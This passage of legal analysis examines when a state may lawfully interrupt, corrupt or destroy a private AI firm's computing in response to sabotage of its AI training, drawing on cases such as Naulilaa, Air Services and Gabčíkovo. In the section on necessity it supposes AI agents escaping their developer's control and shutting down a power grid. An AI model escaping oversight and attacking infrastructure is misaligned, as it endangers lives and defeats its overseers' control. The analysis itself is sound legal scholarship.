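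Few lawyers would have hesitated to call it force if saboteurs had smashed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz with hammers. The experts behind the first Tallinn Manual agreed that Stuxnet, the cyber operation against Natanz, was a use of force, and some thought it was an armed attack. The commentator in The National also classes it as an armed attack. Yet according to Corn and Jensen, no state has publicly called it a use of force. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* adds that no state or international organisation has called it an armed attack.

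This silence is poor evidence that governments thought Stuxnet lawful. Iran may not have wanted to publicise the damage or face demands at home for retaliation, and other governments may have wanted to keep the option of doing something similar. But the silence leaves the threshold less certain than the comparison with hammers suggests. In 2020 Iran's armed forces said that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes material damage in a "widespread and grave manner". Broken machines in a single plant might not meet that test.

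A could do much the same to F by disabling the cooling in F's data centre until the chips burned out. A should assume that this would be a use of force, because the damage would be physical even if A's agents caused it remotely.

### The three replies to Firm F

| Reply | Is it force? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Temporary interruption | Almost certainly not | The sudden shutdown injures people or ruins equipment |
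| (ii) Deletion or corruption of models | Probably not | A corrupted model causes an accident, or the loss disrupts much of B's economy |
| (iii) Destruction of the data centre | Yes, by explosives or by code | Nothing realistic |

The second reply combines two operations with different risks. If A deletes a model, users notice that it has stopped working, but a corrupted model may go on giving answers that look normal. Suppose B's electricity company uses F's model to balance its grid, and the corrupted version overloads a substation. Australia would consider the indirect consequences that a state could reasonably have expected, so A could not avoid responsibility by saying that it only altered numbers on a computer.

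According to Dias, wrecking only a few of F's servers would still be a use of force, because the ban covers even minimal military force. Lahmann has taken the opposite view. Stroppa treats the destruction of a single smartphone as a low-intensity use of cyber force, though far too minor to be an armed attack. On that approach, A could not lawfully destroy even one of F's machines as a countermeasure.

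### The case for allowing a little force

If B wrecks some of A's servers, it may have used force without committing an armed attack. If so, A can't use force in self-defence, and Article 50 also bars it from using force as a countermeasure. Zweifach argues in *Plugging the Gap* that this protects aggressors from military counter-strikes. On Zweifach's account, the drafters of the Charter created the gap intentionally because they put peace before justice, but they also expected the Security Council to police smaller conflicts, which it has largely failed to do.

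In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, Judge Bruno Simma of the International Court of Justice proposed a way to narrow the gap. The US Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another. The Court held that self-defence did not justify the attacks. Simma agreed with the result but wrote separately that a state may answer force short of an armed attack with proportionate military measures. These would have to be strictly defensive and come soon after the other state's use of force, and allies could not join in. Simma relied on a passage in the Nicaragua judgment where the Court said that lesser uses of force may justify "proportionate counter-measures" by the victim, but did not say that these must be peaceful. A minority of the Tallinn experts also favoured forcible countermeasures.

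Corn and Jensen (2018), in *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, share Schmitt's worry that unworkable conditions push governments towards more aggressive responses. They would relax rules such as those on prior notice and collective action. Their argument favours giving states more freedom to use cyber countermeasures below the threshold of force, but it offers little direct support for Simma's proposal.

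An arbitral tribunal rejected forcible countermeasures in Guyana v. Suriname in 2007. In June 2000, Surinamese patrol boats had ordered an oil rig to leave disputed waters within 12 hours or face the consequences. The rig was working for a private Canadian company under a licence from Guyana. Suriname fired no shots, but the tribunal found that it had threatened force. Suriname argued that the order was a lawful countermeasure to make Guyana stop drilling. The tribunal disagreed, citing Article 50, because countermeasures may not involve force.

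The tribunal was dealing with a threat to a drilling rig, not a defence against incoming fire, so its award is not a full answer to Simma. But the Commission knew the Nicaragua judgment when it drafted Article 50 and made no exception for small amounts of force. An exception would also be easy to abuse, because each state would decide for itself whether the other had used force first, and both the damage from a cyber operation and the identity of the culprit are often in doubt.

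A would gain little from Simma's argument anyway. It might justify burning out a server while B was using it to wreck A's machines, but not destroying F's data centre to retaliate against B for an attack that had ended.

### Hospitals, private data and embassies

An operation well short of force can still be unlawful if it affects "fundamental human rights" under Article 50. Lawyers agree that these include rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency, such as the right to life, and absolute bans, such as the ban on torture, but they disagree about which other rights qualify. Dias thinks that whether a right is called fundamental matters less than whether the injured state would breach a human rights duty that binds it.

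Suppose ambulance dispatchers in B's capital use F's model to decide where to send crews, and hospitals use it to read scans. A one-hour interruption could then kill someone. Dias warns that cyber operations against healthcare providers can affect the rights to life and health.

The better reading of Article 50 is that A may not knowingly endanger patients in B, even if they are outside A's jurisdiction. A might object that it owes human rights duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction. Dias accepts that this may be a significant limit in practice, since governments and courts disagree about how far such duties reach abroad. But Article 50 would then do little to protect the people most likely to suffer. The Commission's commentary discusses harm to the population of the targeted state, and cites a UN committee's distinction between pressing a country's governing elite and inflicting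 suffering on its most vulnerable people.

A therefore has to find out who depends on F before it acts. It could interrupt only the computers that F uses for training, or leave alone the services that hospitals use. If A cannot tell these systems apart from outside, it should choose another target.

Privacy is a less obvious problem. To find F's models, A's agents may pass through stored conversations with millions of users, some of whom are in A. A would need a legal basis for collecting any personal data, even if it was looking for something else.

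Article 50 also protects diplomatic archives and documents. If B's embassies store their files with F, A may not read or destroy them. Deeks's example of disabling a server that handles the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications comes close to this limit if the server also carries embassy correspondence. The Commission included this protection because governments in a serious dispute need to keep talking.

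### Could wrecking an AI data centre be an armed attack?

Self-defence would free A from many of the conditions on countermeasures. A could use force and would not have to demand compensation or choose a reversible method. But Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack, and most governments that have addressed the point follow the International Court in reserving that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force is enough. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations.

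If B's agents blew up the building that housed A's programme, A would have a strong claim to have suffered an armed attack. The Tallinn experts thought a cyber operation qualifies if it causes significant damage to property, even if it kills no one. If B's malware burned out a few racks of servers, A's claim would be much weaker, because the Court has distinguished armed attacks from "mere frontier incidents".

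A would no doubt argue that the servers held its most valuable technology. That might help its case if the programme ran something the country depended on. Norway says that severe damage to critical infrastructure may amount to an armed attack, and New Zealand gives the example of disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and loss of life. Losing a lead in AI research is a different kind of harm, and governments have not said that causing it could amount to an armed attack.

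B's other two attacks would not qualify as armed attacks. The Tallinn experts excluded intelligence gathering and cyber theft, which covers the copying of the weights. The corrupted training run caused no physical damage, and the Netherlands has pointed out that states disagree on whether an operation without such damage can be an armed attack, however serious its consequences. A could argue that B's operations together form one armed attack. The Tallinn experts accepted this for related operations by the same attacker if their combined effects are grave enough, and France and Singapore agree. The commentator in The National objects that no court has endorsed this for campaigns of smaller attacks and that it would make retaliation too easy to justify. In any case, the theft and the corrupted training run together caused little destruction.

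Even after an armed attack, A may use only the force it needs to stop or repel it, and must act during the attack or soon afterwards. Force is a last resort. Stroppa notes that under a 2012 US presidential directive, officials were to consider first whether law enforcement or defending their own networks would be enough. Bombing F's data centre would not stop saboteurs who work for B's intelligence service and have no connection to F. Bombing it months later in retaliation would be an armed reprisal.

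Some governments and the Tallinn experts would let a state act just before an armed attack if waiting would leave it unable to defend itself. The state would need reasonable grounds to believe that a particular attack was about to happen.

Self-defence could justify action against F in two ways. Buchan, in *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence*, argues that the right covers any measure necessary to repel an armed attack, including peaceful ones. If B was directing an armed attack through F's computers, A could interrupt them without first meeting the procedural conditions for countermeasures. This makes sense, since a right to bomb a machine should include a right to switch it off. The argument applies only if there is an armed attack to repel.

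The other concerns an armed attack that F launched on its own initiative. The International Court has traditionally treated self-defence as a right against states. Most of the Tallinn experts would also allow it against private attackers, and would let the victim act on another state's territory if that state was unable or unwilling to stop them. A minority thought force on the territory of a state not responsible for the attack was unlawful without that state's consent or the Security Council's permission. Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept self-defence against private attackers in cyberspace.

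### Why necessity rarely works

Necessity may look more promising to A because it does not depend on anyone's wrongdoing. A would not have to prove that B was behind the attack, or explain how harm to F puts pressure on B. The Commission's standard example also involved private property. In 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

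But A would have to meet all the conditions in Article 25: its act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of B or of the international community. A would also lose the plea if it had helped to bring about the danger.

Hungary failed to meet most of the conditions for necessity in the 1997 Danube case. It had abandoned its part of a joint dam project, which it said threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest. But it found that the dangers were too uncertain or too distant, that Hungary could have dealt with them by other means, and that Hungary had helped to create the situation.

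A plea of necessity faces similar problems with each of B's attacks. Once B has ruined the training run, the peril has passed, and necessity is not meant to help A recover $400 million. If B has copied the weights, it will still have them after A disables F. If B is still damaging servers, A can usually disconnect its own systems instead, and disabling F's data centre could help only if the attack is coming from there.

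The plea could work in a different emergency. Suppose AI agents running on F's computers have escaped its control and are shutting down A's power grid in winter. F does not answer, B says it cannot reach the company, and A's engineers cannot block the agents without cutting off the grid's own controls. Interrupting F's computing for a few hours might then be the only way to prevent deaths, and A would not have to show that B had breached any duty. But the plea could fail if B's hospitals relied on the same computers, because A might then be protecting its own patients at the expense of B's.

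Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, notes that lawyers have given necessity far less attention than self-defence and countermeasures as a response to cyber operations. Schaller has some doubts about the Tallinn Manual's account of necessity, though it looks clear and convincing at first glance. In practice, A would have little freedom to choose its response, because necessity requires that no other course be open. In the power grid example, A could not delete F's models if pausing the agents was enough, and it would have to let F resume work as soon as the danger had passed. A also could not destroy the data centre by force, because under Article 26 necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

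## Proportionality to the injury

A response that involves no force can still be unlawful if it is too severe. Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. If A's response exceeds that limit, A commits a breach of its own.

A countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach, and copying the attacker's method does not guarantee a proportionate response. If one state floods another's websites with traffic until they fail, and the victim responds in kind, the two attacks may do different amounts of harm. Tsagourias points out that the effect depends partly on the extent of the target's networks. A country with plenty of spare servers may be barely affected by an attack that would paralyse a country with few.

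The "rights in question" include B's as well as A's, and the position of other states may also count, according to the Commission's commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*. A first assesses proportionality itself. Dias thinks a tribunal that later reviews this assessment should consider A's circumstances when A acted.

### The same word in self-defence and in war

Lawyers also speak of proportionality in self-defence and in the conduct of war, but there they compare different things.

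| Area of law | What lawyers compare |
|---|---|
| Countermeasures | The harm done by the reply, with the injury, the gravity of the breach and the rights in question |
| Self-defence | The force used, with what it takes to halt and repel the attack |
| Law of war | The expected incidental harm to civilians, with the military advantage the attacker anticipates |

Roberto Ago, one of the Commission's special rapporteurs, wrote in 1980 that a defender may have to use far more force than the attacker did, because what matters is whether the defence succeeds. In war, a commander has to weigh civilian harm before each attack, whatever the enemy did first. Neither test helps A justify deleting F's models, even if F's work has military value, because Article 51 starts from what B did to A.

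### Three deaths and six forts

In October 1914 Portuguese troops killed an official and two officers from German South West Africa, now Namibia, who were visiting the Portuguese post of Naulilaa in southern Angola. Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*, a case summary, attributes the killings to a series of mistranslations.

The governor of the German colony ordered reprisals. Troops destroyed the fort of Cuangar on 31 October and attacked four smaller posts between 4 and 15 November. On 18 December a larger force defeated the Portuguese at Naulilaa, took the fort, and left for home the next day. The award, printed in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), misdates some of these events to 1915, but *Naulila 1914* (Zollmann, 2016) places them all in 1914.

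The tribunal did not decide whether a reprisal had to be even roughly proportionate to the offence. But it held that reprisals "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" were unlawful, and that Germany's reprisals were disproportionate in this way. Germany had also attacked without first demanding satisfaction.

An armed reprisal like this would now be unlawful however small it was. Naulilaa now provides only an outer limit on proportionality. It rules out a response as disproportionate as destroying six forts over three deaths, but it doesn't help much with a close case.

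### An airline order that never took effect

The dispute over Pan Am's change of aircraft in London was much closer. The full award is in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). Pan Am planned six flights a week in each direction from 1 May 1978, with passengers moving from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727 in London. On 3 May French police surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and sent it back with its passengers still on board. The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration. On 31 May the US aviation regulator ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July.

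The Commission describes those flights as suspended, but the order never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July. The tribunal therefore compared losses that Air France would have suffered with losses that Pan Am said it had suffered.

France argued that the ban would have cost Air France far more than Pan Am had lost. It also objected that the United States was taking away an undisputed right because France had refused a disputed one. The United States replied that the two services were roughly equivalent.

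Neither side gave the tribunal enough evidence to compare the losses properly, so it made what it called a "very approximative appreciation". It also considered more than the airlines' financial losses. The United States had built its air transport policy on agreements with many countries, and the French refusal raised a question of principle for that whole policy. Taking this into account, the tribunal found that the American measures did not appear clearly disproportionate.

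All three arbitrators voted for that answer, which was advisory. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator on the French side, accepted the method but wrote that he had "serious doubts" about the proportionality of the measures. His doubts are understandable, because if proportionality depends partly on the principle at stake, a state can nearly always find a principle to cite, and nobody can say how many lost flights would be proportionate to it.

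The tribunal was aware of the danger of escalation and said that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party" (extracts in IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case*, 2016).

### The diversion of the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification, but that the diversion was disproportionate and so was not a lawful countermeasure.

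The Court relied on a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, which held that all the countries along a navigable river have equal rights to use it, and extended this principle to uses other than navigation. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river, deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water and continued to affect the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian area along the river. The Court found this disproportionate because of the kind of right Czechoslovakia had overridden, without weighing the losses from Hungary's withdrawal against the value of the water.

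F's models are not a shared resource, so the case does not apply to them directly. It would be more relevant if A disabled an undersea cable that B shared with A or with its neighbours. More generally, the case suggests that A cannot establish proportionality just by showing that it suffered the larger financial loss.

These cases also explain the wording of Article 51. The Commission's 1996 draft required only that countermeasures not be "out of proportion" to the breach and its effects, which was close to the wording in Naulilaa. The final text requires them to be commensurate with the injury, because the Commission feared that the negative wording left too much room for abuse. In 2002 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body described Article 51 as a recognised principle of customary law.

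### May the reply exceed the injury if nothing less would work?

If B's government could easily tolerate F losing $400 million, a reply that did no more harm than B's attack might achieve nothing. The United States, Japan and Ireland argued during the drafting that the proportionality test should include the need to induce compliance. A countermeasure could then be more serious than the breach if nothing milder would work. Denmark and the Tallinn Manual seem to agree. Austria went further in 1992 and suggested that necessity should replace proportionality as the test of whether a measure was punitive.

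Tsagourias makes the fullest argument for this view. In most areas of law, a measure is proportionate if it is not excessive for its purpose. If A only wants compensation, it is natural to judge the measure against the injury, but if A also has to overcome B's resistance, it may need to apply more pressure than B's attack did. Tsagourias quotes the legal scholar D. J. Bederman, who took Air Services to mean that the law must permit some escalation, because otherwise a wrongdoer will not find the victim's threats credible.

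The Commission took the opposite position. Its commentary says that proportionality limits even measures needed to secure compliance. Dias agrees, because necessity concerns whether to take countermeasures at all, while proportionality concerns how severe they may be. Merging the two conditions could make punitive measures look lawful. Dias also checked the two sources that the Tallinn Manual cites on this point, the Commission's commentary and a book by James Crawford, and found that they suggest "quite the opposite".

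The Commission's reading is better. Article 51 mentions the injury, the gravity of the breach and the rights in question, but not how stubborn the responsible state is. If stubbornness raised the limit, A could do more and more harm to F the longer B refused to pay, and A would decide for itself when milder pressure had failed. Air Services only weakly supports the other side, because the tribunal never asked how much pressure would make France give in. It said that countermeasures should restore equality between the two states and encourage them to keep negotiating.

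This reading can leave A with no lawful countermeasure, because a response too weak to make B comply serves no permitted purpose, and one severe enough to do so may be disproportionate. This is a serious objection, particularly when a small state faces a rich one. But countermeasures have never guaranteed the injured state compensation, and A could still use retorsion or go to court if one had jurisdiction.

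The two views also differ less than they seem to. The Commission lets the injured state take into account the gravity of the breach and the principle at stake, so a reply may do more harm than the original loss and still be proportionate. Proportionality also depends on which other measures were available, and this has tended to restrict the injured state. In the Archer Daniels Midland case, the tribunal found Mexico's sweetener tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued American compliance without impairing the protection it owed to investors.

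### What $400 million would justify

B's corruption of the training run cost A $400 million and delayed it by three months. Suppose A is choosing between interrupting F's computing for 30 days and deleting F's models.

| | 30-day interruption | Deletion of models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to F | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Compared with A's $400 million | 15% | Five times as much |
| Delay to F | 30 days | One year |
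| Compared with A's three months | About a third | Four times as long |

On these figures alone, the interruption would easily be proportionate and the deletion would not. To defend the deletion, A would have to argue that the gravity of the attack and the principle at stake justified a difference of $1.6 billion. The argument about inducement could support deletion only if A showed that a long interruption would not have induced B to comply. Deletion is also a separate problem because A could not reverse it.

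Proportionality also limits how long the interruption can last. F loses $2 million a day, so its losses would reach $400 million after 200 days. B's attack is over and A's injury is no longer growing much, so A cannot assume that an interruption that was proportionate in the first month will still be proportionate in the seventh.

The figures leave out whatever A's lead in AI was worth. Losing three months may matter little if A's programme was years behind, but a great deal if it was about to finish first. A might claim that each lost month was worth $1 billion, which would raise its total injury to $3.4 billion and make a $2 billion reply look modest.

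But A would have to value F's time too. At the same rate, a year's delay would cost F another $12 billion, for a total of $14 billion. The deletion would still do about four times as much harm as B's attack. The interruption would cost F about $1.06 billion, less than a third of A's loss. A can improve its case for deletion only by arguing that a month of its own time was worth much more than a month of F's, perhaps because F was far behind. A tribunal would want evidence for that, and the market for AI models changes so fast that any estimate would be open to challenge.

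A has a stronger argument from the principle at stake. It could say that B's attack threatened every state's freedom to run a research programme without sabotage, much as the French refusal affected American air policy beyond one route. The argument would be weaker if A had sabotaged other countries' programmes or publicly denied that such sabotage was unlawful. B could invoke its own principle, that governments should not make private companies bear the losses from disputes between states. A's principle might excuse a reply somewhat larger than its loss, but it would be hard to excuse one five times as large on that basis.

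The table also includes only F's losses. If 3,000 businesses depend on F and each loses $100,000 during the interruption, the total rises by $300 million to $360 million. The $60 million option then causes nearly as much loss as B's attack. Some of these customers could have arranged a backup, but A should not assume that all of them did. Tsagourias gives a similar example, in which flooding one country's online banks with traffic also disrupts banks in neighbouring countries. The responding state should take that harm into account, along with the effects on individuals.

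Proportionality is harder to assess if B only copied A's weights, because A has no repair costs. Article 51 concerns A's injury, which weakens any argument based on what B saved by not training a model itself. Dias notes that the nature of the rights and the gravity of the breach matter more where the harm is difficult to quantify, as it is with stolen data. A short interruption might still be defensible if the copying was unlawful. Deleting F's models would be harder to defend, because the copying destroyed nothing.

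If B carried out several attacks, Tsagourias would let A measure a single response against their combined effect. A could then add the cost of the wrecked servers to the $400 million. It should leave out any operation that broke no rule, because lawful conduct does not justify countermeasures.

### Malware that spreads and computers that others share

These calculations all assume that A's operation has the effects A planned. Malicious software can spread, so Dias wants the state that releases it to think far ahead about the consequences.

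The older *Cysne* case supports this. Britain had broken a rule on which goods a navy could seize as contraband. Germany responded by adding items to its own contraband list without authority, and then sank the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship carrying them. The tribunal ruled against Germany. According to IILJ's notes, it accepted that a lawful reprisal may also affect citizens of an innocent state, but only as an unintended effect that the injured state tries to avoid as far as possible. A will find it difficult to describe the damage as incidental if it releases self-spreading software and takes no steps to contain it.

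*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European technology policy institute Interface, lists loss of control among seven warning signs of an irresponsible operation. It mentions software that spreads by itself without a reliable off switch, code that operators wrote with generative AI and did not review properly, and tools left behind that criminals can reuse. The list is policy advice, not law, but a tribunal could reasonably ask why A had ignored such well-known risks.

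For the interruption of F's computing, A could take several precautions:

- It could use software that cannot copy itself, checks which machine it is on before doing anything, and switches itself off after a set time.
- It could test the software on a copy of F's systems, including the steps for restoring service.
- It could begin with a few hours and watch the effects before continuing for 30 days.
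- It could remove its tools afterwards and close any access it had opened.

Shared cloud systems need particular care because F may rent its computers from a cloud company that also serves banks, shops and government offices, and one physical machine may run work for several customers at once. If A cuts the power or disables the software that manages the whole data centre, it will stop the work of all these customers. Blocking F's account, or only the program that schedules F's training jobs, would do much less harm to the others. Even then, A has to check what else depends on that account, because F might use the same login system to train its models and to run a service that hospitals rely on.

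The harm also depends on timing. Interface gives the example of a temporary power cut, which people in Rome could probably cope with in mild autumn weather but which could endanger lives in Kyiv when it is below freezing. Similarly, an interruption at F could do little harm during a quiet week but a great deal during an election or a flood, if the authorities were using F's models to answer emergency calls.

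A may also have to pay for harm that its own software did not cause directly. After the battle at Naulilaa, the Portuguese commander abandoned the forts south of the Cunene river. Local people rose against Portuguese rule and looted the area, and Portugal sent an expedition in 1915 to retake it. Portugal claimed compensation for the revolt as well as the forts, but Germany denied that it owed any for such indirect damage. The tribunal generally allowed compensation only for direct damage, but it made an exception for part of the indirect damage where further harm was to be expected. If A interrupts F's computing and a cloud company shuts down the rest of its data centre to contain the intrusion, A could face a similar claim, because such a shutdown is a predictable response.

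## What states say and do, and whether allies may help

Most of the rules applied so far took shape before governments worried about cyber operations. States could loosen them, but custom changes only when states both follow a new practice and accept it as law. In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue quotes the International Law Commission's view that belief without practice is "mere aspiration". Governments have published many opinions on cyber countermeasures but shown almost no practice.

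### What a published position is worth

Harold Koh's speech for the US State Department in 2012 began the practice of states publishing detailed views on how international law applies to cyber operations. By June 2025, 33 states had done so, and by October 2026 Khotcholava counted 37. Some wrote because the UN asked them to. In 2018 the General Assembly requested contributions from the 25 states in a group of experts, and 15 sent one, seven of them for the first time. Others timed their statements to influence negotiations. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published theirs before the final session of a UN working group in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

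Nearly all the states in Delerue's survey say that an injured state may take countermeasures. Brazil doubts this, as described earlier. The positions of China, Cuba, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union do not mention countermeasures.

Kasper and Veersalu found that 17 NATO members had national positions by early 2026, and that only Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had no position of any kind. ComplexDiscovery reports that the allies agree on the basic law of countermeasures and that none asks for a new treaty. This agreement supports the ordinary rules, and A could not cite it as evidence that the allies have accepted looser ones. Kasper and Veersalu also warn that an ally's silence on a point does not mean it agrees.

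Kubo Mačák, who discussed the subject with representatives of almost 50 countries, wrote the study that urged governments to clarify the legal weight of these documents. According to Scottish Legal News, he sees them as more than political declarations because they contain legal reasoning. He also suggests that the International Law Commission could examine their legal weight, or that the International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion on it.

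Denmark calls its paper an official position and says it clarifies the basis on which Denmark will respond to unlawful acts, while Switzerland calls its own paper "neither exhaustive nor conclusive". If both papers took the same view of advance notice, the Danish one would be better evidence of what a state accepts as law.

Another weakness is that governments usually write these papers without a particular dispute in mind. It is easy to claim a right to act without notice when nobody is about to use it against you. A's lawyers should therefore start with B's own position, if it has one. Suppose B wrote in 2021 that a state may skip notice whenever a warning would ruin its response. This would not prove a rule of custom, but B would find it awkward to complain that A gave no notice before interrupting F's computing.

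### What states have done

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany compared the Tallinn Manual with what states do in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018). They studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the Manual's first edition appeared in 2013. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Manual's rules, and that governments varied in how much they wanted legal certainty. They also thought that a growing need to coordinate responses might make the rules more attractive.

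Delerue writes that, as of mid-2025, no state had yet publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, although some may have carried them out in secret. States have often responded to cyber operations with sanctions, and the European Union has had a special procedure for this since 2017. But lawyers usually regard these sanctions as lawful in themselves, which makes them retorsion. The sanctions therefore do not show which duties governments think they may suspend in response to a cyber operation.

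Governments openly call their actions countermeasures when it suits them. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their land, sea and air routes to Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. They later defended the closure as a countermeasure before the International Court of Justice. The closure was hard to hide, so they had good reason to offer a legal defence. A government that interrupts a data centre remotely can often avoid giving one by not acknowledging the operation.

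An operation that a government admits to without giving a legal justification is poor evidence of what the law allows. The United States has acknowledged conducting offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine. Lawyers could defend these as countermeasures, as part of Ukraine's collective self-defence, or as operations too minor to breach any duty. Each defence implies a different rule, and if other governments did not object, we cannot tell which one they accepted.

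A secret operation is weaker evidence still, because other governments cannot approve of or protest against something they do not know about. If a journalist later exposes it, they may learn what happened but not whether or why the state thought it was entitled to act. The state may have believed the operation was lawful and kept quiet to protect its methods, or it may have known it was breaking the law and hoped to get away with it. If A secretly disabled F's computers and a newspaper found out two years later, lawyers would learn very little from the incident about whether private AI firms are lawful targets.

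A public operation would be much more useful to them. If A announced that it had interrupted F's computing for one day to make B pay for the ruined training run, and explained why it thought this was lawful, other governments could accept or reject a specific legal claim. If most of them accepted it and other states later did the same, the practice could help establish a rule. But A would also become the test case, and if other governments rejected its argument, their protests would strengthen the case against the next state that tried it.

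States' published positions give A some support for acting without notice, but much less for choosing a private target. A general statement that states may take cyber countermeasures does not settle whether a state may disable an uninvolved company.

### The American plan to use private hackers

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed an order letting private companies carry out some offensive cyber operations for the United States government (Chertoff 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). In its national cyber strategy, published that March, the government had promised to "unleash the private sector", according to *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

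The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets out a scheme under which vetted companies may propose operations against foreign criminal groups, ranging from covert surveillance to the destruction of computer systems. Each company must first sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require a bond of at least $1 million. An official from each department must review every operation and approve it in writing. The officials may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force. If a company finds that it has gone beyond what the officials approved, for instance by entering a computer in the United States by mistake, it must stop and report this at once.

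The White House requires the companies to act under the government's control and on its behalf, which largely settles that their conduct is attributable to the United States under Article 8. If a company damaged the wrong server in another country, the United States would struggle to argue that the company had acted on its own, because it has promised "complete oversight and control".

The White House does not call such operations countermeasures, and whether they could be is a separate question. A countermeasure must answer a breach by a state, but the programme targets criminals. It excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If a gang is independent, the United States could accuse its host government only of failing in due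 diligence, a duty that the United States does not accept in cyberspace. For most operations, the United States would therefore need the consent of the country where the computers are, or would have to argue that the operation breached no duty to that country.

Gangs with some ties to a government are harder to classify. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, points out that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to tell from the government. For example, a gang that usually works for its own profit might attack an American hospital on the instructions of Russian intelligence. The gang is not wholly under Russian direction, so it could still be a target under the programme. The attack on the hospital would count as Russia's conduct under Article 8, so the United States might also have grounds for a countermeasure. But the United States would have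 to meet the other conditions, including the demand to Russia, and Russia might treat an operation against the gang as one against its own intelligence service.

Two commentators criticise the plan from a French point of view. Puel (2026), in *Le nouveau projet de Trump ?*, compares the companies to corsairs, private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies, and argues that the plan directly threatens "our sovereignty". Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, argues that private "hack-backs" are unacceptable from France's perspective and that the rest of the world should not allow them.

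The plan's defenders can fairly answer the charge of private vengeance by saying that it does not let companies strike back on their own. The law firm WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026) reads the plan the same way, since the government must approve, supervise and control what the companies do. Puel's objection still stands, because an American contractor who breaks into a hijacked server in Lyon enters a computer on French territory, even if criminals are the ones using it. Government control only makes it clearer that the United States is responsible.

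Like corsairs, the companies could also have a financial interest in finding targets, because they may sign commercial agreements with other businesses, which can pass them information about threats. The two officials who approve a company's proposals may depend on that company for much of what they know.

### Why a company cannot take countermeasures itself

Suppose A's programme buys its computing from a private contractor, and the contractor breaks into F's systems in retaliation for the ruined training run, without telling A. The contractor cannot call this a countermeasure, because B owed its duty to respect A's sovereignty to A, so A is the injured state even if the contractor lost more money. The contractor also owes B no duty under international law that it could suspend. Its employees have probably committed a crime in B, and perhaps in A.

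Practical reasons also support this rule. A company can't negotiate reparation for its government, and it may not know whether the government is already doing so. If several victims struck back independently, B could face uncoordinated operations that no single government could call off once B complied.

If A knew of the contractor's plan and let it go ahead, most governments with published positions would say that B could accuse A of failing to exercise due diligence. If A instructed the contractor, the operation would be A's own. It could then be a countermeasure, but only if it met every condition that applies to A's intelligence service.

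A should be careful about whom it hires to break into F's systems. The best people for the job may work for another AI developer, which would profit from F's losses. If A hired one of F's competitors, B would say that A's purpose was to help its own industry. Mexico lost the Archer Daniels Midland case on the same objection.

### Two ways for an ally to join in

A may not have the skill to reach F's systems, but one of its allies may have it. Delerue distinguishes two kinds of countermeasures that governments often confuse, both taken by states that are not injured.

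States take third-party countermeasures to defend a duty owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression, or to a group of states under a treaty that protects a common interest. When another state breaches such a duty, a state may be entitled to complain even if it suffered no damage itself. The Commission left open whether that state may also take countermeasures. Lawyers have since pointed to much practice that might support a right to do so, including asset freezes, trade restrictions and flight bans aimed at Myanmar's military rulers, the Gaddafi government in Libya, the Assad government in Syria, and Russia and Belarus over Ukraine.

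Delerue uses "collective countermeasures" to mean those a state takes at the request of an injured state, even though the breached duty was owed to the injured state alone. The International Court of Justice rejected something similar in the Nicaragua case. The United States said it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, whose armed opponents Nicaragua had allegedly supported. The Court held that even if the allegations were true, only those three countries could have taken proportionate countermeasures.

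The judgment is strong but not conclusive evidence against collective countermeasures. The United States had used force, which would have ruled out countermeasures anyway, and the three countries had not asked for its help. Crawford thought the Court might have decided differently if they had asked. A could put a clear request for help on record, though the Court's words about "a third State" contain no exception for states that were invited to help.

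### Estonia's proposal and the states that answered it

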